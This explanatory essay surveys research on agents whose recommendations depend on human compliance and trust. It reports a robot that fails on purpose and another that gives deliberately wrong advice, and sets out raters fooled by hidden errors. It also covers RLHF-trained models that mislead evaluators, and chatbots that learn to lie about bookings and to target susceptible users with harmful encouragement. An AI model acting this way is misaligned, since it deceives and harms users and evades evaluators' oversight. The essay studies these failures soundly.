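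A yes-or-no compliance function is often too simple. A driver may accelerate by only half as much as the system advises, so *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) assigns a probability to each action the person might take after each recommendation. This makes the model more realistic, but it also gives the agent a new reason to mislead. If a driver always goes 10 km/h faster than the system advises and the safest speed is 80 km/h, the agent gets the best result by recommending 70.

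### A robot that fails on purpose

Compliance also changes with experience. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who become less likely to follow treatment advice if it is burdensome, and who may gain confidence or grow tired as they follow it. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), workers follow health advice more often when they trust the system, and the system gives no advice while their health loss is small. An agent in such a setting has to consider how its advice will affect later compliance.

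Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that plans in this way. It clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team earns these rewards:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
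|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from whether the person steps in. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Chen and colleagues call their version the trust-POMDP. Its human model has one part for how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention, and another for how trust affects what the person does. If $b$ is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the rewards for success and failure, the person lets it continue with probability

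$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b\,r_S + (1-b)\,r_F)}}.$$

This probability is 14% for the glass when $b = 0.6$ and 86% when $b = 0.9$. For a bottle it is always at least 50%, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty. The robot therefore does best to start with the bottles and leave the glass until the person has seen it succeed with them.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored changes in trust and went for the glass first. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants who had the trust-aware robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot and 20 participants, interventions fell by 71% for the glass and to zero for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. But reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and a human model that included trust fitted people's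 choices only slightly better than one without it. The experiments are good evidence for starting with the bottles, but weaker evidence that managing trust improved the results.

The robot never failed in those experiments. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave it a 90% chance of dropping the glass, allowed it to fail on purpose with any object, and lowered the bottle reward to 0.3. Letting this robot take the glass is worth $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$ points on average, so the person should step in. The robot began with the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles, which made the person more likely to step in for the glass. If the person stepped in, their trust was already low enough that the robot did not need to fail.

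Failing with all three bottles loses the robot at most 0.9 points. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass, since $0.9 / 7.8 \approx 0.12$. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot averaged −1.36 points. A robot that maximised trust averaged −1.65, so more trust did not mean better performance. Chen and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as calibrating trust, because people should not trust this robot with a glass. But the robot does this by giving people false evidence about how well it handles bottles.

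### Wrong advice for a distrustful person

How an agent responds to low trust depends on what its human model predicts a distrustful person will do. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares two such predictions in simulation. A robot and a person search 15 sites that may contain a threat. At each site, the robot scans first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but going without it harms the person's health if there is a threat. The reward penalizes a weighted sum of lost time and lost health, so it matches the team's goal.

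Trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ for good experience and $\beta$ for bad, and expected trust is

$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If a recommendation is right, $\alpha$ rises by 10. If it is wrong, $\beta$ rises by 20, because failures affect trust more than successes do. With $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 100$, trust starts at 0.33. A correct first recommendation raises it to 0.38, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.29.

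In both models, the person follows the advice with probability $t$. In the *disuse* model, a person who doesn't follow it relies on their own judgement. In the *reverse psychology* model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If the person's own judgement is right with probability $q$, the chance that they end up doing the right thing is:

| Person's response to distrust | After correct advice | After wrong advice |
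|---|---|---|
| Disuse | $t + (1-t)q$ | $(1-t)q$ |
| Reverse psychology | $t$ | $1-t$ |

Correct advice is always better for someone who ignores advice they distrust, but if they instead do the opposite of that advice, wrong advice is better whenever trust is below 0.5. At a trust level of $t = 0.33$, wrong advice leads to the right action 67% of the time, compared with 33% for correct advice. Wrong advice also lowers trust, which makes the next wrong recommendation more likely to lead to the right action. After three wrong recommendations, trust falls to 0.24 and that likelihood rises to 76%.

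The simulated robot's optimal policy exploits this by giving wrong advice when trust is low, and even when trust is slightly above 0.5, because wrong advice lowers trust faster than correct advice raises it. Guo and colleagues call this behaviour manipulative and warn that people might eventually stop using the robot, an effect their 15-site mission is too short to include.

To correct the behaviour, they add a bonus to the task reward $R_m$ at each site $k$ where the recommendation turns out to be right:

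$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(\text{trust rises}), \qquad \lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if trust rises and 0 otherwise. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last, so it encourages the robot to build trust early. The robot may still go back to giving wrong advice near the end if trust is still low.

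This table shows average task scores and final trust over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot with an accurate scanner and a person whose trust starts at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's human model | Person's actual behaviour | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 (trust 0.22) | −833 (trust 0.35) |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 (trust 0.22) | −763 (trust 0.35) |
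| Disuse | Disuse | −711 (trust 0.48) | −713 (trust 0.48) |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 (trust 0.48) | −877 (trust 0.48) |

If people really do the opposite of what they are told, a robot that models this scores 110 points better than one that doesn't. It succeeds by misleading the person, even though its objective and its model of the person are correct. The bonus removes 65 points of that advantage. It only partly corrects the behaviour, since final trust is 0.35, compared with 0.48 for a robot that plans for disuse.

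When trust starts at 0.67, the bonus barely lowers the score. Even when the robot plans with a reverse-psychology model and the person behaves as that model predicts, the score only drops from −798 to −801. In this simulation, honest advice causes large drops in score mainly when the robot has already lost the person's trust.

A follow-up paper, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), limits how much task reward a robot can lose by pursuing a trust bonus. It gives each level of trust a value $\Phi$, and the robot receives a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. Over a mission of $N$ rounds, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_{N+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$, so only the first and last levels of trust matter. The robot can't collect extra reward by losing trust and regaining it,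 as Knox and Stone's robot dog could by pacing in front of the door. If $\Phi$ ranges from 0 to 50, the robot loses at most 50 points of task reward. The guarantee doesn't limit how much misleading advice the robot gives during the mission.

### How much a wrong human model costs

In the same simulation, the team does worse when the robot has the wrong model of the person. If a distrustful person ignores advice but the robot expects them to do the opposite of what it recommends, it deliberately gives bad advice for no benefit, and the team scores −809 instead of the −711 it gets with the correct model. A more accurate scanner doesn't help, because the robot learns more about the threats but still gives the wrong advice. With the correct model, a better scanner improves the score from −727 to −711, but with the wrong one the score changes from −803 to −809.

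A developer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet can compare the possible losses. Planning for reverse psychology gains 110 points if distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot advises and loses 98 if they just ignore the advice, so it gains points on average only if more than about 47% of them do the opposite. That seems a high proportion to assume. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people sometimes respond this way, but they don't estimate how many would do so in a mission like this one. *ToP-ToM* (2023) also explored reverse-psychology strategies, with uncertainty about how trust works, but only in simulation.

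Disuse is easy to mistake for reverse psychology when there are only two options, because anyone who doesn't take the recommended one has done the opposite. Comparing people's choices with and without advice can distinguish the two. If 60% of people wear the gear when the robot gives no advice, and only 40% do when it recommends the gear, the recommendation is putting people off. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's framework assumes that recommending an action can only make people more likely to take it. This assumption would rule out the wrong-advice strategy, but it could fail for some people.

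People also differ in how their trust changes. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone and report their trust after each house. The Beta model predicted trust well for two groups, one whose trust was generally high and one whose trust stayed low, but did worse for a third, the "oscillators", whose trust changed rapidly. The drone's planner used the reverse-psychology model for everyone, and the study did not test whether participants behaved that way.

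An error about how often people comply may only make a recommendation slightly worse, while an error about what they do when they refuse can lead the agent to recommend the opposite of what would help. For example, the study assistant should switch from medium to hard sessions if the student's chance of accepting a hard one is above 60%. If the true chance is 65% and the assistant believes it is 50%, it recommends a medium session worth 2.4 expected points instead of a hard one worth 2.6.

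More data will not always correct the model. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when a recommendation matches what the person would have done anyway, the agent can't tell whether the person followed it. They also warn that any rule for how compliance changes over time may be wrong, because people refuse for many reasons, such as having better information, disliking algorithms or wanting something different. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's framework excludes the first reason by assuming that the person knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. An agent built on that assumption would plan around the Alibaba workers' sensible refusals. Assistance games offer a way to learn from such refusals, because they treat the person's behaviour as evidence about what the person wants.

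### Tact and manipulation

The study assistant recommends a session that is not the best one, as a good human tutor might. This seems acceptable partly because the assistant could tell the student that the hard session teaches more but that they are more likely to finish the medium one, and the recommendation would still work. If it instead claimed that the medium session was the most effective, it would be getting compliance through a false belief.

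The robot that gives wrong advice about protective gear could not explain itself in this way. Anyone who knew what it was doing would do the opposite of what it advised, whatever their level of trust, and anyone else could be hurt by following the advice. The speed recommendation has a similar problem, since a driver who knew that the system was subtracting 10 km/h might add 20. People do sometimes ask for this kind of help, as when they set an alarm clock ten minutes fast. A driver who had chosen such a setting would have much less reason to complain.

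The deliberate failures with bottles are harder to judge, because their purpose is protective and the person would probably agree with it. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm can't speak, so it has few ways to warn anyone. A robot with a screen could display "I often drop glasses", which would give the same warning without misrepresenting its skill with bottles. The human model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. If they discovered that it was failing on purpose, they would learn much less from its later failures.

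It is useful to test whether the agent could explain its advice, but advice can pass this test and still be unacceptable. For example, an employer's scheduling system could openly pressure workers into accepting bad shifts. It also matters whose goal the agent is pursuing and how easily the person can choose something else. Even recommending the medium session becomes harder to defend if the assistant does so for years without mentioning the hard one, because the student may come to believe that the medium session is the most they can do.

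A robot rewarded for keeping trust high could learn to deny its failures. Guo and colleagues' trust bonus encourages honesty because, in their simulation, only correct recommendations raise trust. But real people's trust also depends on what a robot tells them about its mistakes. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) studied how people's trust changed when a delivery robot failed and then explained the failure, apologised for it or denied it. Long explanations were most effective at repairing trust, and denial at preventing its loss.

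## Gaining approval through false beliefs and susceptible users

People judge an agent by what they believe it did, so a delivery robot can keep a person's trust by denying its failures. The same is true of ratings. If a chatbot tells a user it has reserved a restaurant table when the booking system was down, the user will be pleased, and their thumbs-up will reward the false report exactly as it would have rewarded a real booking. *Feedback gaming* is reward hacking in which the agent gets good feedback by manipulating the person who gives it. Flattery is a mild form, and experiments have produced much worse ones.

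### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training rewards when raters see only part of what the agent does. Each run of the agent is a sequence of states $\vec{s}$ with a true value $G(\vec{s})$. The rater sees only some observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, such as a log file, and has to guess what produced them. If $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability the rater gives to run $\vec{s}'$ after observing $\vec{o}$, the run appears to be worth

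$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}')\right].$$

Raters choose between runs by this apparent value. With enough of their choices as training data, a reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, rather than $G$, so training favours the policy whose runs look best to raters.

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to raters with the one that is truly best. The first shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the second and raters overestimate it by more. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it by less but its true value is lower, which means the agent has given up some value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues prove that when neither policy is best on both measures, the one that looks best must show at least one of these faults, assuming that a given state always produces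 the same observation. Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

One example of deceptive inflation is an agent that sets up software. Installing the drivers for a graphics card earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools for the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off the error messages, but a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than an open one. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation. A rater who thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5) values the run at −2.

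| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. The rater is already quite suspicious, but hiding errors stops benefiting the agent only if the rater thinks there is more than an 83% chance that a silent log means a failure.

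Overjustification can occur when the rater is too suspicious. The agent now installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and each is equally likely. The log normally shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can prove its success with a long, detailed log, but this subtracts 1 point because the user doesn't want to read it. If the log shows no errors and the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed, a success worth 6 points in total appears to be worth $0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$.

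| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install Python and stop | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Add NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Add NumPy with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent learns to produce the long log. More trust doesn't solve the problem either, because once the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the policy that looks best is to stop after Python and take credit for a library the agent never tried to install. With these numbers, no level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because trying to install the library risks a visible failure that doing nothing avoids.

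A developer who knew what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, Lang and colleagues found that a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can't recover information missing from the ratings. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the rater's choices can't show how they value the two cases separately. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a single probability.

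### Making wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval has this effect on real people. In one task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers had noticed that people check programs similarly, by writing two or three easy tests.

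They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' work from before and after training. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, while the students could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
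|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, since readers used the full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

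Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, have since found serious problems in the code behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions, and the reward model was not given the passage at all. The model being trained could do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

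They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on several details of the setup. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although its code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

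In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that many companies cut off long texts in training, and that their own team hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check it. Studying that situation is reasonable, but their paper had presented the setup as standard practice and hadn't mentioned either restriction. People did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers. However, the corrected version suggests that a model that can find the right answer may get more reward by giving it, so the experiment is best read as evidence about tasks where the agent can't find the right answer and the rater can't check it.

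### Four kinds of simulated user

Unlike paid evaluators, chatbot users have their own wishes, and the chatbot may know a lot about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users in four settings. Another language model wrote 128,000 situations to start the conversations.

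| Setting | Why bad behaviour earns good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking assistance | The user can't see that the booking failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user feels good just after a harmful choice | To leave out risks and encourage the choice |
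| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

A language model played each user and predicted how that user would rate the chatbot. The researchers specified in the model's instructions what kind of person to play, so they decided in advance that some users would reward bad behaviour, but they did not tell the chatbot how to exploit this. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. At that point its behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic, apart from some of its action advice.

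Williams and colleagues trained the model with repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. KTO suits thumbs-up data because users seldom compare two answers to the same message. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the researchers kept the best- and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples. They continued until ratings stopped rising. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), who later extended the experiment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, report that a round had 160 conversations and that the ten best and ten worst were used for training.

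Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and then became more extreme. One user was a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose. When he asked about taking some before a critic's visit, the model called a small hit "a great idea". It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection would probably make little difference. In the booking setting, the model received an error message that included an instruction not to give false information, but it still announced a successful reservation. It also strongly agreed with a user who thought political violence was sometimes necessary, and offered Stalin as an example of a leader who got results.

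Williams and colleagues also let a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before it answered. This reasoning almost never led it to reject the harmful advice. The model nearly always justified the advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate them. A developer who searched the reasoning for stated bad intentions would have found few.

### Targeting a small minority

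In those runs, every user gave exploitable feedback. That is a fair assumption for the booking setting, where nobody can see the failed request, but many real people would rate a therapist more highly for telling them a hard truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy talk setting with a mixture of users. The chatbot received a short history of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

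The researchers gave this model the same message with two different user records. In the message, a man wrote that he kept shouting at his kitchen staff and his wife and wanted to stop. When the record described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

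Training can teach a model to treat a small group of susceptible users differently because a policy can choose a different action in each situation. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honest advice, while everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 points, and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02. Encouraging only the susceptible users earns 1.00. This raises the average by only 0.02 over honest advice for everyone, but it gains a full point in each conversation with a susceptible user. The way the researchers selected examples may also have helped the model learn this behavior. A round of 160 conversations would contain about three susceptible users, and if the model pleased them greatly, their conversations could make up almost a third of the ten selected as good examples.

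The model can identify susceptible users without a description of their character. In further experiments, where half the users were susceptible, it could use arbitrary traits, subtle differences in how people wrote, or their reply to its first answer, although some of these cues made it slightly harder to tell users apart. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations has much richer information about its users.

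This kind of targeting barely affects an average. Imagine that a developer examines 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with susceptible users, and that training raises the rate of harmful answers to those users from 1% to 90%:

| Who is talking to the model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (200) | 1% | 90% |
| Other users (9,800) | 1% | 1% |
| All users | 1% | 2.8% |
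| Standard test with no user history | 1% | 1% |

Average satisfaction would go up, and the expected number of harmful answers in a random sample of 50 conversations would rise only from 0.5 to 1.4. The standard test wouldn't detect the behaviour, because its questions don't contain the cues that trigger it.

Williams and colleagues found this pattern on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, where higher scores are worse. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, while the original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12. Another model, given general safety examples throughout its training on therapy conversations, scored only 0.06 on the first sycophancy test but still encouraged harmful behaviour in those conversations. To find the problem, a developer has to test the model on the kinds of users and conversations it was trained on and report the results for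 each group. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the training conversations.

Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped only in some settings, and sometimes the model learned a subtler way to get the same approval.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The weakest part of this experiment is that none of the feedback came from real people. A language model told to play a gullible user may reward encouragement more consistently than a gullible person would. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real users are susceptible or how harmful a chatbot trained on their ratings would become. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of people to give such feedback in some situations, which is plausible. Testing it on real people would have meant repeatedly giving them a chatbot that was learning to harm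 them.

Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence from real people, but Chandna and colleagues' re-examination has weakened that support. Carroll worked on both the simulated-user experiment and the critique. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, and their doubts concern paid annotators. Users' ratings probably contributed to sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, though that isn't a case of learned targeting. Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. That is suggestive, but a handful of cases can't show that the training caused them.

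In a follow-up by Eshuijs and colleagues, the result depended strongly on the setting. They trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of susceptible and other users, and measured how much more harmful each model became towards the susceptible ones. Larger models targeted susceptible users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

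To find out why, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only when the prompt also described susceptible users as vulnerable and their messages no longer sounded different from other people's. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing when someone wants approval. People rarely say they are vulnerable in ordinary chat, so the second ability seems more worrying there.

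Earlier safety training gave some protection in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitative behaviour. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so a harmful answer had to be fairly common before training could reinforce it. Rare answers have a better chance of being reinforced when the ten best conversations are picked out of 160.

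These users were simulated too. The researchers checked their measure of harm against human judgements and found good agreement. But when they used a second language model to predict users' satisfaction, its predictions agreed poorly with those of the model that had supplied the reward, so neither model is a precise substitute for real users.

### Asking after the consequences

If ratings are wrong because people don't yet know what happened, a developer can ask for ratings later. A diner will learn that a booking was false when they arrive at the restaurant. Someone who tries to use NumPy will find out whether the agent installed it, so the quiet installation would get its full value of 3.0 and stopping after Python would get only 1.0.

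Waiting to see the results of advice is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect training data is hard to defend. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the results instead. After the conversation, a real or simulated user makes a decision, such as buying a product. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing it.

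They explain the benefit by comparing two values. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ the expected value to the person of what they will then do. An immediate rating reflects the *foresight value*, while a later one reflects the *hindsight value*:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[EU(s,z)].$$

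The foresight value uses the person's own belief $b$ about the state of the world, and the agent can change that belief by talking. The hindsight value uses the simulator's estimate $P^W$ instead. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the agent can't change that estimate by talking. The conversation still affects what the person decides to do, as advice should.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Telling the customer this leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. Claiming that one model has 8K gets a delighted rating and leads to a purchase worth −1. Even if the simulator wrongly reports 8K in one case out of five, and so values the purchase at +1, the false claim has an expected reward of $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 1 = -0.6$, which is still less than the 0 for telling the truth. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because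 if the simulator always wrongly reports that one brand has 8K, the agent can earn reward by steering customers to that brand.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendation and course advising. The chatbot saw a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable option sold for $800 scored 0.8. For each task, a large Llama model played the customer and simulated the outcomes for 11,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller Llama models.

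In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the customers' actual benefit fell until it was negative, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When the evaluator saw the outcome before rating, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the benefit became positive. In one example where no television had 8K, the model trained on immediate ratings listed two as having it, while the model trained with hindsight answered that none did. Hindsight also helped in the other two tasks, and it made models trained only on shopping more truthful in general tests such as TruthfulQA. In an online study, real participants made better choices with the hindsight-trained model and were more satisfied with it.

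*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines how training on immediate ratings changes a model's language. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping test, the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and it used more empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers. A check for outright falsehoods would miss several of these.

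Shopping is a favourable case for hindsight because the outcome is quick to check and depends on a table of features. Customers find out on delivery whether a television has 8K, though they may never learn that a cheaper one would have been enough. Liang and colleagues tested both limited and complete information about the outcome, and real customers usually have something closer to limited information. Outside shopping, someone whose program contains a security flaw may not find out for years, and someone whose political views a chatbot has flattered may never discover the harm.

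Feedback given after users act can still reward bad advice if it comes before the harm. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, users acted before giving their later ratings. The transplant patient skipped the medicine, felt wonderful and came back to say so, which rewarded the advice. Asking again after one day would have produced worse feedback than not asking again, because relief comes at once and organ rejection comes later. A simulator could show the later outcome only if it can predict the effects of missed doses, and a developer can check those predictions only against data from people who have experienced those effects. Over months or years, the agent may also change what the person wants, and therefore how they judge the result.

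## Changing what people want, and when training learns to do it

An agent can raise its future ratings without deceiving anyone, by making the person who gives them easier to please. Suppose that the study assistant's student comes to like whatever kind of session they have been doing:

| Student | Rating of easy sessions | Rating of hard sessions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| After a month of easy sessions | 4.9 | 2.5 |
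| After a month of hard sessions | 4.0 | 4.4 |

After a month of easy sessions, the student is glad to have had them and would hate to switch. If the sessions had been hard instead, the same student would prefer hard ones and would probably approve of that choice too. Because the sessions shape the preferences the student later judges them by, asking the student afterwards can't show which month was better.

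The 4.9-star and 4.4-star ratings aren't directly comparable, because the student had different standards when giving them. A month of hard material may have made the student a stricter judge. Hard sessions also teach four times as much, but a student who has lost interest in the skill no longer counts that as a benefit. The assistant has caused a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants caused by the agent's own actions, so the target has changed along with the ratings.

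### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term *user tampering* for when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions or preferences to get more engagement later. The paper defines the term with a *causal influence diagram*, a chart of what affects what in an agent's environment. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing directly affects another, and a dashed arrow shows what the agent knows when it decides.

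The simplest diagram of a news recommender has an arrow from each recommendation to the record of the user's clicks, and another from that record to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for what the user wants, $\theta_t$, which the recommender never observes. Reading can change a person's interests, so it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the next value of $\theta$. This creates the path

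$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+2}.$$

A recommendation changes what the user wants, which changes later clicks and so the reward. When a path runs from an agent's decision through some variable to its reward, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea as a test of whether it would matter if the agent could choose its decision's effect on that variable separately from the decision's other effects. The paper also proves that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally, in its formal sense, only if such a path exists. Intentional tampering is therefore impossible without a path, though the existence of a path shows only that tampering might increase the reward.

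For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Evans separate what a recommender could learn from what it has learned. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by affecting $\theta$. A trained recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. For example, a recommender might show left-wing articles to a left-wing reader in both worlds. That choice doesn't count as exploiting tampering, even though the reader may drift further left as a result.

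They then simulated a recommender that could gain from tampering. It offers each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side tends to make the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which seeing a lot of opposing content made people more polarised.

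Suppose each opposing post raises the user's click rate for their own side by a tenth. If the recommender shows only left-wing posts, it gets $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, those get 0.7 clicks, but they raise the click rate for left-wing posts to the limit of 0.75. The other 23 posts then get $23 \times 0.75 = 17.25$ clicks, for a total of about 18.

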